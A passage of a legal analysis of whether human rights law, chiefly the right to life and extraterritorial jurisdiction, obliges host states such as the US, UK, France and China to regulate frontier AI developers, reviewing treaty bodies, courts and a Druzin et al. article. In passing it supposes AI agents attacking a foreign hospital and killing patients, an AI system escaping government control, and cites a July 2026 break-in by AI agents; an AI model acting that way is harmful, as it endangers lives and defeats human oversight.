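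In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the Court disagreed with a different treaty body. The Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave in 2017, and Qatar sued under the convention against racial discrimination. The committee that monitors the convention had taken the view that the treaty could cover differences in treatment based on nationality. The Court said it had carefully considered this view, but it applied the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and concluded that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. It held, by eleven votes to six, that it had no jurisdiction over the case.

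After these two judgments, a court would probably give considerable weight to the Committee's views on kidnappings and military detention. The Committee has held them consistently since 1981, and they prevent a state from evading the treaty by acting across a border. Its views on controlling a company's activities are newer, and its members disagreed about them. To follow them, a court would also have to read "subject to its jurisdiction" very broadly, so that it covers someone who has never had any contact with the state.

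## Do other courts and governments accept duties to people abroad?

Courts and treaty bodies disagree about what a state must control before it owes human rights duties to someone in another country. The Human Rights Committee considers control over an activity that endangers the person's life enough. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view a year earlier, and two other United Nations committees agree with it. The European Court of Human Rights requires control over the person, so a patient in Manila endangered by a British AI model would probably have no claim against Britain in that court. The International Court of Justice has not chosen between these approaches.

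### Control over the activity

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, whose parties are mostly Latin American states. In 2016 Colombia, worried about construction projects that might damage the Caribbean, asked the court how far a state's environmental duties extend. The court answered in November 2017 with *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*. According to the court's summary, when activities in one state harm people in another by damaging the environment there, those people are within the first state's jurisdiction if it failed to meet its environmental obligations.

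Under the full opinion, this requires a causal link between the activity and the harm to the person's rights. The state must also have effective control over the activity, which puts it in a position to prevent the harm. The judges also reasoned that a state should not let activities on its territory deprive another state of the ability to protect its own people. That argument suits frontier AI well, because the Philippines cannot inspect a model in California to protect its hospitals.

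The wording of the American Convention made this conclusion easier to reach. A 1968 draft covered people in a state's territory "and subject to" its jurisdiction, but the governments removed the reference to territory before adopting the treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights refers to both territory and jurisdiction, so the same reasoning does not automatically apply to it.

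The Inter-American Court also set limits. It said that jurisdiction over people abroad is exceptional, and that a state is responsible only if the damage is serious enough to threaten life or personal integrity. It rejected Colombia's suggestion that a treaty protecting an area of sea could by itself bring everyone in that area within a state's jurisdiction. The opinion deals only with environmental damage, although its reasoning about control and causation does not depend on pollution.

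The judges first defined jurisdiction as authority or effective control over a *person*, but then accepted control over an *activity* as enough when damage crosses a border. They did not fully explain how one amounts to the other, which weakens their reasoning.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child nevertheless adopted the same test in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021) and four parallel decisions. Sixteen children from several countries had complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were doing too little to cut their emissions. The Committee accepted that each state controlled the sources of its emissions, because it could regulate them, and that harm to children elsewhere was reasonably foreseeable. It also held that a state keeps its own share of responsibility when many states cause the harm together. But it dismissed the complaints because the children had not first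 gone to court in the five countries, so it did not decide whether any of those states had violated the children's rights.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors a companion treaty to the Covenant that protects rights including the right to health. The Committee concluded in its *General Comment No. 24* of 2017 that a state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations abroad by companies it can control. A state may be in breach even if other causes contributed and it did not foresee the violation, as long as the violation was reasonably foreseeable. Under this interpretation, a state might have to answer for an AI agent that shut down a foreign hospital even if every patient survived, whereas a claim based on the right to life would have to show a danger to life.

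In 2025 the Inter-American Court returned to the subject at the request of Chile and Colombia. Corina Heri reports in Columbia Law School's *Human Rights in the ICJ's Climate Opinion* that the Court kept its 2017 approach, under which a state's impact on people abroad can establish jurisdiction. The new opinion also requires more of states, setting what Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, describes as an "enhanced" standard of due diligence for the climate emergency.

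None of the main host states has joined the American Convention. But Observatoire Nature's *Analytical Summary of Advisory Opinion OC-32/25* (2025) explains that the opinion also covers members of the Organization of American States that have not joined, through the organisation's charter and the American Declaration of 1948. The United States is a member, though its government has long said that the Declaration is not binding.

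African human rights bodies may come to recognize the broadest duties. In a 2015 general comment on the right to life, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that a state's duty to protect people abroad may depend on its control over "either the perpetrator or the victim". A state that controlled an AI developer could meet that test even if it had no power over the people at risk. The Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court for a climate opinion in May 2025, and the court was still considering the request at the end of that year. No African state hosts a leading developer, so such an opinion could serve only as an argument in the main host states.

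### Why the European Court refused

The European Court of Human Rights disagreed with these bodies in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), a case brought by six young people in Portugal. They blamed 33 governments for the heatwaves and wildfires that climate change was bringing to their country. They were plainly within Portugal's jurisdiction because they lived there, but they had to show that they were also within the jurisdiction of the other 32 states, including the United Kingdom and France.

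The European Court normally finds jurisdiction abroad when the state controls an area, usually through its army, or when its agents have authority over the victim, for example by holding someone in custody. It has repeatedly held that a decision's effect on someone abroad is not enough, and a state's ability to help is not enough either. Relatives of French women and children in camps in north-eastern Syria argued that France could bring them home. The Court held in 2022 that this ability did not make France answerable for ill-treatment in the camps, although it found jurisdiction over a separate complaint about the right to enter one's own country. In 2020, the Committee on the Rights of the Child had reached the opposite conclusion about French children in the same camps, reasoning that France had the power to protect them.

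The young Portuguese applicants proposed a different test, control over a person's "Convention interests", such as life and health. The judges accepted that a state has ultimate control over the public and private activities on its territory that produce emissions, that these emissions contribute to harm elsewhere, and that the people harmed have no part in that state's democratic process. But they refused to extend the law, because jurisdiction requires control "over the person himself or herself". There is an exception for intentional killings by a state's own agents, but it would not help someone endangered by a private AI company.

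The judges also feared that the proposed test would have no limit. Transport, housing, farming and other basic activities produce emissions, and the damage can appear anywhere, so almost anyone affected by climate change could come within the jurisdiction of any state that had joined the European Convention. They thought this would create an "untenable level of uncertainty" and turn the Convention into a global climate treaty. They rejected a compromise that would have protected only people inside its member states, because they saw nothing about climate change that justified that limit.

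The judges did not accept that their refusal left people unprotected. They reasoned that each state still had to answer to people within its own jurisdiction for its share of the problem, and that governments could deal with one another through the United Nations climate process. The case against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

This decision weakens the case for using the duty of prevention to widen human rights jurisdiction. The judges found that the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles did not help the applicants. The articles mainly govern relations between states, and they separate an activity within one state's jurisdiction from its effects within another's. A state may therefore owe its neighbour a duty to prevent harm without having jurisdiction over the neighbour's people. The judges also said that the Inter-American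 opinion and *Sacchi* both rested on a notion of jurisdiction that European case law had not recognised.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog describes a human rights court's rejection of accountability for activities inside a state's own territory as dismaying at first glance, but predictable from the earlier cases. Most of those cases concerned soldiers, prisoners and diplomats. A test of control over the person makes sense there, because the state could affect the victim only by sending somebody to him. A government that fails to regulate a dangerous company at home can do just as much damage without any contact with the victim, and the European test does not account for that kind of power.

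### Does the fear of unlimited jurisdiction fit AI?

The European Court worried about how many activities would create duties and how many people could claim them. Frontier AI should cause less concern about the number of activities. All 46 parties to the European Convention produce emissions in nearly every part of their economies, but only a few, mainly the United Kingdom and France, host frontier developers. The United Kingdom's liability for climate change could arise from every road and boiler in the country, whereas its liability for frontier AI could arise from only a small number of companies.

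The judges also stressed that emissions do not come only from activities "that could be labelled as dangerous", and that one cannot trace them to particular installations. By contrast, developers and governments already test frontier models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If AI agents in a data centre disabled a hospital's computers, investigators could use the records to identify which agents did it. Tracing a particular heatwave to one country's emissions would be much harder.

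However, the number of possible claimants is just as large. A user in any country can reach a model through the internet, and a virus designed with its help could kill people who had never heard of the developer. If jurisdiction depended on control over people's interests, Britain would owe duties to about eight billion people for each dangerous model. Many more countries could also become host states, because abilities that only a few companies can produce today may be cheap to reproduce in a few years. The models in those countries would be equally dangerous, even if they were no longer at the frontier.

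A court could reduce this uncertainty by recognising jurisdiction only where an identifiable model created a serious danger to life and the state had the power to act on that model. Even if millions of people were at risk, the government would know that it had to test the model and, if necessary, stop its release. The same test would protect all of them, so compliance would not take more work as the number of foreigners at risk grew.

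The argument that nobody is left unprotected is also weaker for AI. Portugal can cut its own emissions, and its residents can sue it if it doesn't. But if the dangerous model is in London, Portugal has little to regulate. It could block the service and improve its hospitals' security, and its residents could demand both. But it could not test the model before release or make the developer guard it against theft, so its residents depend on Britain for those measures.

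The legal obstacle remains. The European Court rejected the proposed test partly because climate change is diffuse, but also because the test would depart radically from established principles, and that objection would apply equally to AI. The best opening is a reservation early in the decision, where the judges limited their ruling to climate change and did not deal with issues such as "more localised transboundary environmental harm". A lawyer could compare the attack on the hospital to a leak from a factory near a border, since both have one source and identifiable victims. But the judges left the matter undecided, and the example they gave is environmental.

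### What national courts have done

National courts have sometimes let foreigners bring claims but have rarely found in their favour. *Extraterritoriality* reports that in *Neubauer*, a 2021 climate case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed people living in Bangladesh and Nepal to join but rejected their claims, while the German claimants partly won. The court reasoned that if Germany delayed cutting emissions, the Germans would one day have to live under drastic restrictions, but people in Nepal would not. It added that Germany could not build flood defences or take similar measures in another country, because its sovereignty ended at its border. This limit matters less for AI, since a host state can regulate developers at home.

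In its 2020 judgment on Arctic oil, Norway's Supreme Court accepted that emissions from burning Norwegian oil abroad could be relevant to the constitutional right to a healthy environment if they also caused harm in Norway. It found that the constitution gives no general protection against effects in other countries. An AI law built on this principle would cover a worldwide pandemic but might not cover an attack confined to one foreign country. The EU's AI Act may have the same limit.

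A German case about drones offers a more promising precedent. The United States relays signals for its drones through its air base at Ramstein in Germany, and two Yemenis whose relatives had died in a 2012 strike wanted Germany to do more to ensure that this use of the base was lawful. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the German constitution can require the state to protect foreigners abroad, but only if there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law and that danger is sufficiently connected to German state authority. The Yemenis lost because the judges did not find a serious danger of such violations. The requirement of systematic violations of international law fits states and armed forces much better than software companies, so an AI claim would face difficulties even in Germany.

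### The International Court of Justice leaves it open

The International Court of Justice first dealt with the geographical reach of the Covenant at length in 2004, when the General Assembly asked about the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel denied that the Covenant applied there, but the Court held that the Covenant applies to what a state does "in the exercise of its jurisdiction outside its own territory". It also found that the treaties on economic and social rights and on children's rights applied in the occupied territory. The Court repeated its conclusion about the Covenant in a 2005 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo and a 2024 opinion on Israel's occupation.

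This contradicts the American view that the Covenant does not apply outside a state's own territory. But Israel and Uganda had forces in the territory concerned, and a government that fails to regulate a company at home is not obviously exercising jurisdiction abroad. So the 2004 opinion alone does not place the patient in Manila under American jurisdiction.

The Court's account of the drafting history helps the patient in Manila more. The Court thought the drafters wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights against their home state that their state of residence should provide. For instance, a Filipino living in Japan should ask Japan, not the Philippines, for a fair trial in a Japanese court. The patient is in a different position if she asks the United States to regulate a developer in California, because only the United States has full authority to do that.

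In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice did not decide whether such a claim could succeed. Paragraphs 394 to 401 set out the question of how far human rights treaties reach, the treaty texts and the earlier rulings. In paragraph 402, the Court said that it "need not determine" when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, because the answer depends on each treaty.

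In the next paragraph, the Court states that governments must take measures to protect the climate to guarantee human rights, which may include regulating private companies. It did not say whether a government owes those measures only to people within its borders. It added that human rights law and customary environmental duties "inform each other", which supports reading them together but does not turn a duty to another state into a duty to that state's people.

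Commentators disagree about how to interpret this restraint. Heri, who worked on the case for a conservation organisation, suggests that the judges may have wanted to leave room for human rights courts to differ. Helen Keller, a former judge of the European Court, notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Right to a Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment* (2025) that the opinion does not discuss *Duarte Agostinho*, and concludes that it leaves the question unanswered. Keller regards the European case law as the strictest on this subject and thinks it remains to be seen which approach is more convincing.

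Jamali, in *Caution and Silence*, points to one sentence of paragraph 402, where the Court emphasised that the scope of human rights treaties and the scope of customary law are distinct. Jamali argues that duties to people abroad could develop through custom, since the customary duties of prevention and due diligence already apply regardless of borders. This would matter for AI because custom could bind China and the United States whatever treaties they had joined. But the Court did not find that such duties already exist. Someone would have to prove that states accept them, and several of the most important states have denied similar claims for years.

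### What the host governments say

**The United States** has most clearly rejected duties to people abroad under the Covenant. In 1995 the State Department's legal adviser, Conrad Harper, told the Human Rights Committee that the Covenant gave people outside American territory no rights against the United States. In its October 2017 observations on the draft of General Comment No. 36, the government repeated this position and rejected the draft's approach to people abroad.

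Harold Koh, one of Harper's successors, disagreed. In a 2010 memorandum, he concluded that the strict territorial reading was not the best one and that the United States had to respect the rights of people under its effective control abroad. The memorandum became public in 2014, but the Obama administration maintained the old position before the Committee that March.

Even Koh's reading would probably not require a state to protect people abroad from its AI developers. He distinguished a state's duty to *respect* rights, by not violating them itself, from its duty to *ensure* them, which includes protecting people from private companies. He thought the duty to ensure applied only inside a state's territory, because protecting people elsewhere could conflict with the authority of the government there. That concern also has little force against regulating a company in San Francisco.

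The American objections do not exempt the United States from the Covenant, but they weaken any claim that all the parties have accepted the Committee's interpretation through their later practice.

**The United Kingdom** maintained in its sixth report to the Human Rights Committee that the Covenant could have effect outside British territory only in very exceptional circumstances. It was prepared to accept that these included British forces holding people in British-run military prisons in Iraq. Those prisoners were under direct British control, unlike people abroad whom a British company's model might endanger.

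**France** has opposed jurisdiction based on effects or on the ability to help. It did so in *Sacchi*, in the cases about the Syrian camps and, alongside the United Kingdom, in *Duarte Agostinho*. But since 2017 French law has required the largest French companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights violations in their operations and supply chains, including those abroad. The law applies only to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, so a small developer with a very powerful model could fall outside it. Still, the law undermines any argument that requiring companies to consider people abroad would be unworkable.

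**China** has not ratified the Covenant, so it has had less reason to take a position on the treaty's reach. But in 2014 the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressed concern that China was not doing enough to ensure that its companies respected rights abroad. The criticism concerned companies working in other countries, but an AI developer can also affect people there from Beijing.

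### Which treaties bind each host state?

The table gives the year in which each state ratified or joined the main treaties.

| Host state | Civil and political rights | Economic, social and cultural rights | Rights of the child | Regional human rights treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | Signed only | Signed only | American Convention, signed only |
| China | Signed only | 2001 | 1992 | None |
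| United Kingdom | 1976 | 1976 | 1991 | European Convention, 1951 |
| France | 1980 | 1980 | 1990 | European Convention, 1974 |

Signing a treaty obliges a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it decides whether to ratify. Poor regulation of one industry would hardly defeat that purpose.

The United States and China have made almost opposite choices about which treaties to accept. The only treaty in the table that fully binds the United States is the Covenant on civil and political rights. It protects everyone's life, but the American government reads it as not applying abroad. China is not bound by that Covenant on the mainland, though it still applies in Hong Kong and Macao. A claim about AI from the mainland would have to rely on the right to health or on the children's convention, which protects the life of every child. An adult and a child killed by the same mainland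 Chinese model in Manila would therefore have different rights against China, if they had any.

The United Kingdom and France have joined all three United Nations treaties, so they are fully supervised by the committees that take the broadest view of duties to people abroad. They also belong to the European Convention, under which people abroad have the weakest case. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because each treaty has its own wording and a state can owe a duty under one but not another. The European decision is likely to carry more weight in Britain, because British law lets people rely on the European Convention in court and has no equivalent for the United Nations treaties.

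Moving the work elsewhere could change which treaties apply. The United Arab Emirates, where an American company might train a model, has joined the children's convention but neither of the two Covenants. The United States would keep its obligations for what the company did in California, but a company that moved its engineers as well as its computers could put its work outside the Covenant that binds the United States.

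## Does the right to life oblige states to regulate frontier AI?

The fullest published argument that it does is a 2025 article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law* by Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars in Hong Kong. They reason in five steps:

1. AI poses a risk of human extinction that is greater than zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a state from acting against such a threat.
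3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including uncertain ones.
4. This obligation covers threats from private developers and threats to people in other countries.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

Some of these steps have more support than others. Courts and treaty bodies largely agree that the right to life can require a state to control private companies. They disagree about whether this duty extends to people in other countries, and the article hardly acknowledges that disagreement. It is also unsettled whether precaution applies to technology in general.

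### Is a risk above zero enough?

Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the opinions of AI researchers as evidence of the risk of extinction. In a 2022 survey, over a third of respondents thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The article adds two technical reasons for concern: people may lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, and they may fail to give it goals that match their own. Druzin and colleagues accept that experts disagree about the probability of extinction and claim only that it is "non-zero".

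A tiny chance of disaster is too low a threshold for a legal duty, because almost any new experiment carries one. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists had to explain why it would not create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. International law requires more. The 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining required plausible signs of danger, and the UN Human Rights Committee requires people who complain of a future harm to show that their risk is "more than a theoretical possibility".

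Widespread alarm among experts probably meets the deep-sea mining standard. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has since strengthened the evidence but falls far short of showing that an AI system could kill everyone.

### What kind of law is precaution?

Precaution could have any of three legal statuses. If it is a general principle of international law, a court could apply it to AI without first finding that states do so. If it is a rule of custom, its scope depends on what states do and accept as law. If it is only a guide to interpretation, it creates no duty by itself but affects how a court reads duties from other sources.

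Druzin and colleagues argue for a general principle. They start with treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, the sea and biodiversity, then turn to treaties that protect human health, such as those on toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also let a government provisionally restrict food imports when the science is incomplete. They add that the declarations behind modern environmental law put human life at the centre, so a principle that protects people from pollution should also protect them from AI.

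The article's own footnotes contain some of the best evidence against this conclusion. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's appeal judges thought that outside environmental law the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle or rule of customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Even in the deep-sea mining opinion, the judges saw only "a trend" towards customary law.

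These authorities are fairly old, and international judges have since given precaution more weight. But the two most important recent opinions, from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2024 and the International Court of Justice in 2025, both concerned the climate. Precaution is therefore well established as a guide to interpretation, and there is a strong case that it is customary environmental law. The health treaties help extend it beyond the environment, but they do not show that states have accepted it for every dangerous technology.

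### A duty to act or permission to act?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't require governments to act.

On the weaker reading, which the international lawyer James Crawford described, precaution can justify regulation but does not require it. If France banned an American AI model and the United States complained to the WTO, France could cite the 2001 ruling on its asbestos ban, which allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But allowing France to ban the model would not oblige the United States to regulate its developer.

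For the stronger reading, Druzin and colleagues cite the law of the sea tribunal, the European Union's courts and the judge Antônio Cançado Trindade, who thought the principle could oblige states to act. The court rulings are of limited value here because in each of them the state already had a duty, for example to protect the sea or public health, and precaution governed how much evidence it needed before acting. A lawyer relying on these rulings for AI would still have to identify such a duty.

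The most demanding version would reverse the burden of proof, so anyone releasing a model would first have to prove it safe. The authors think this would be logical because developers hold most of the information about the danger. They concede that it does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice rejected such a reversal in the Pulp Mills case.

The article bases the original duty on the right to life, so its claim about general principles matters less than it seems to. If human rights courts already interpret the right to life in a precautionary way, the argument can succeed even if precaution is not legally binding on its own.

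### The benefits that regulation might delay

Some opponents of precaution object to its consequences rather than its legal status. John McGinnis, an American law professor, calls the case against regulating AI for existential risk "overwhelming". He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is speculative, and would postpone such regulation until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that precaution would slow economic growth and social progress.

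McGinnis draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005) by Cass Sunstein, another American law professor. Sunstein argues that strict precaution forbids every option, because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. For example, a rule that delays a dangerous drug may also delay a cure.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the critics have left out half of Sunstein's view. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should keep a large margin of safety and use the cheapest measures that achieve it. Druzin and colleagues also distinguish "cost-effective" measures, which the Rio Declaration requires, from measures that pass a full comparison of costs and benefits. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador in the 1991 climate negotiations, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us", to argue that if regulators wait for better evidence,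 it may come too late.

Small differences in how much AI rules reduce the risk of extinction can determine whether they save lives overall. Suppose that a set of rules would delay medical advances and so cause 100,000 deaths. If the rules cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, they would save 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, and would do more harm than good. If they cut it by 1 in 10,000, they would save 800,000, which is far more than the deaths they cause. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no reliable answer.

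The reply answers McGinnis's use of Sunstein well, but the Anti-Catastrophe Principle is a policy proposal that doesn't bind any state. It also doesn't settle how many deaths from delay a government may accept. People who would die waiting for a new medicine have a right to life too, and the article itself notes that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encourages states to use AI to protect life.

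### A shooting and a rubbish tip

The European Court of Human Rights has the most detailed case law on protecting life from other people, but its first leading case does not help the argument that states must regulate frontier AI. In 1988 a former London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and killed his father. The family thought the police should have stopped him. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the court held that a state breaches its duty to protect life from other people only if it knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person. It found no violation of the right to life.

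Almost no danger from AI would meet that test, since officials cannot name the victims of a future pandemic. But the Court has developed a broader duty for dangerous activities. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the slum beside it, according to the case summary *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. Experts had warned the authorities about methane two years earlier, and in 2004 the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court reasoned that the duty to protect covers any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", and especially dangerous industries.

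Two Russian cases extended this approach. *Budayeva* (2008) concerned mudslides that killed people in a mountain town. *Kolyadenko* (2012) concerned a badly managed reservoir that flooded homes in Vladivostok, and the Court found a violation of the applicants' right to life even though they had survived.

The explosion and the flood had both happened before anyone went to court, so it is misleading for Druzin and colleagues to describe cases of this kind as being about threats that "had yet to materialize". The hazards were also well understood. People in Istanbul knew that methane could explode, even though they didn't know when the tip would. By contrast, experts disagree about whether the hazard of a runaway AI system exists at all.

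A judgment from January 2025, which the article does not cite, supports it better. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste around Naples and Caserta. Italy's parliament heard about rising cancer rates there in 1996, but the government did not begin to map the pollution systematically until 2013. Italy argued that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness.

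The European Court of Human Rights rejected this defence in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, citing "a precautionary approach". The general danger had been known for years, and one of the state's main duties was to investigate it. If uncertainty removed the duty, a government could escape responsibility by failing to investigate. Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causation. This approach fits frontier AI closely because a host government that never tested its companies' models could not rely on its ignorance of what they can do.

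However, the Court required a "real and imminent" risk, even for dangerous activities. The threat must be serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable, and close in space and time. Nine of the applicants failed at the outset because they or their relatives had not lived in the 90 municipalities that Italy had listed as polluted. In 1997 the Court had rejected a claim by neighbours of a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. That case was about access to a court rather than the right to life, but the risk from a runaway AI system is more like the risk from a reactor that will probably never fail than the risk from burning waste.

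The European cases therefore give good support for regulating AI models that tests have shown can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but less support for regulating AI to prevent human extinction.

They also show what regulation would involve. For dangerous activities, a state needs rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must inform the people at risk. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) reported that, after *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy had to prepare a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. But governments have wide discretion over how to protect life, and the Court will not impose an impossible burden on them. Under this standard, a host state would struggle to defend having no binding rules for frontier developers, but would have a much better chance of defending imperfect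 ones.

### Islands with ten years left

The Human Rights Committee's test is broader on paper. *General comment No. 36* refers to "reasonably foreseeable" threats and does not require them to be imminent. It also provides that states should "pay due regard to" the precautionary approach. That wording is cautious and covers only the environment, so anyone applying it to AI must argue by analogy.

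Druzin and colleagues cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022) as evidence that the Committee considers harms that are years away. In that case, people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia was doing too little about climate change, which they expected to make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this danger, but the article leaves out that the islanders lost their right-to-life claim.

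The long period counted against the islanders. The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned that 10 to 15 years "could allow for intervening acts by the State party" to protect them or, if necessary, relocate them. Australia had already spent 15 million Australian dollars on one island, Boigu, including a sea wall more than a kilometre long, and planned more walls. The Committee could not conclude that these measures were insufficient. But it found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their home and private life and to their culture by building the walls too late.

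Five members would also have found a violation of the right to life. Three of them, Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin, objected that the majority had taken too strict a test from a refugee case. They preferred the "reasonably foreseeable threat" test from an earlier case about pesticides in Paraguay, and thought the urgency and permanence of climate change made precaution essential. Opinio Juris' *Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections* (2022) also criticises the majority for not applying the general comment rigorously.

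*Billy* is therefore weak authority for a duty to prevent extinction, but the majority's reasoning does not excuse a state that does nothing. The time remaining before the harm helped Australia's case because Australia was using it to build seawalls. A host state that expected dangerous AI systems in ten years and had no plan for them would be in a worse position. Australia can also raise a seawall that turns out to be too low, whereas a government may be unable to regain control of an AI system that has escaped.

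### Crossing the border in one paragraph

Druzin and colleagues extend the state's duty from citizens to foreigners abroad in a single paragraph. They rely mainly on the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion, cite *General comment No. 36* and *Yassin v. Canada* in footnotes, and conclude that the principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life that begins in a state's territory. They need little more argument to cover private developers, because it is well established that a state must protect people from companies as well as from its own agents.

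It is unclear whether the right to life obliges states to regulate frontier AI. The article presents the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion as one about climate change, but Colombia had asked about construction projects in the Caribbean, and the opinion covers only environmental damage. The complaint in *Yassin* failed. The article does not discuss *Duarte Agostinho*, in which the European Court refused in 2024 to extend its jurisdiction to people abroad whom a state's emissions endanger.

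That omission matters because much of the article's case for acting on uncertain threats comes from the European Court. Its rubbish tip and reservoir cases help extend the argument beyond environmental harm, but the court does not protect people in other countries from such dangers. The Inter-American Court and the Human Rights Committee do protect people abroad, but they have endorsed precaution only for the environment. The article cites no ruling that applies a precautionary right to life to a technological danger with victims in another country.

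Nor does it show that such people are within the host state's jurisdiction under a treaty that binds that state. Even Yuval Shany, whom the article quotes in favour of dealing early with the causes of death, took a narrow view of jurisdiction in the Italian shipwreck case. The article points out that the right to life is also customary law, which would bind China even though China has not ratified the Covenant. States accept that they may not kill people arbitrarily, but it is much harder to show that they accept a customary duty to regulate companies for the benefit of foreigners.

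### Extinction and smaller disasters

The limits on a state's human rights duties to people abroad matter little in the case of extinction. The United States has right-to-life obligations to everyone on its territory, and a system that killed all of humanity would kill them too. If those obligations require the American government to prevent extinction, it must do so for its own residents. The same measures would protect Kenyans equally, even though Kenyans would have no claim of their own against the United States.

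Most of the argument becomes stronger if AI agents attack hospitals in one foreign country and 5,000 patients die. Criminals already attack hospitals, developers can test whether a model would help them, and a court would not have to decide whether humanity might die out. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation after 39 deaths in Istanbul, so 5,000 is plainly enough. The argument also hardly depends on the claim that precaution is a general principle, because ordinary evidence is enough to foresee the danger.

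Sunstein's principle helps less with this attack because a society can recover from it and improve its rules afterwards, so costs and benefits would carry more weight. The main difficulty is that the attack endangers only people abroad, so the government's duty to American residents does not require it to act. The patients' families would have to show that the government also owes a duty to people outside the country, which is the step the article proves least well.

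A pandemic that killed thousands in every country would be an easier case, because the host state would have a duty to protect its own people from it. The right to life is therefore least reliable as a basis for requiring regulation when all the victims are foreign, which is also when the host government has the least reason of its own to act.

### What others say about states and AI companies

No one seems to have published a reply to the article, so the objections to its legal reasoning remain largely untested. Other writers and institutions agree with parts of its conclusion, but they usually claim less or offer fewer reasons.

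*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the strongest claim, asserting that people have a right under international law to have their governments protect them from catastrophic harm by AI. It relies on the Covenant's rights to life and security and on the ban on genocide, which no state may set aside. The ban adds little to the argument, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a developer who lost control of a system by accident would have no such intent.

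*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes states' duties as extending to private actors within their "control or influence". If influence were enough, the United States would have a duty over any AI company that depended on American chips, which is much broader than anything courts have recognized.

Staff at Partnership on AI are more careful, writing in Just Security that states must prevent human rights harms from AI agents within their borders and "arguably beyond" them. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that a binding framework might be necessary to strengthen protection across borders and specify what that protection means for AI. The need for such a framework would suggest that existing law is less clear than Druzin and colleagues think.

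United Nations human rights officials have called for AI regulation, though mostly because of dangers other than threats to life. In a 2021 report mainly about privacy and surveillance, the UN human rights office asked for moratoria on high-risk AI systems until adequate safeguards were in place. A more recent speech in a UN transcript calls human rights law "a binding legal framework" for AI and mentions due diligence and impact assessments.

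Some human rights advocates would resist making extinction the priority. In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) urged the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance to base its work on people's present experience "rather than hypothetical future risks". The coalition supports the moratoria and wants the Dialogue to recommend bans on some uses of AI. A law that required developers to assess and reduce threats to life could serve both these advocates and those who put extinction first, but they would disagree about which threats regulators should examine first.

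Partnership on AI's staff propose that the UN appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights, an independent expert who would clarify how existing law applies to AI agents. The rapporteur's opinion would not be binding, but it could help by setting out when a person endangered by a foreign AI model comes within the host state's jurisdiction, a question that Druzin and colleagues do not address.

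## Who could hold a host state to these duties?

A UN rapporteur could interpret these duties but not enforce them. Enforcement depends mainly on other governments and on which procedures a host state has accepted. The main host states have avoided nearly every procedure that could produce a binding ruling against them.

### Can a state complain before anyone is hurt?

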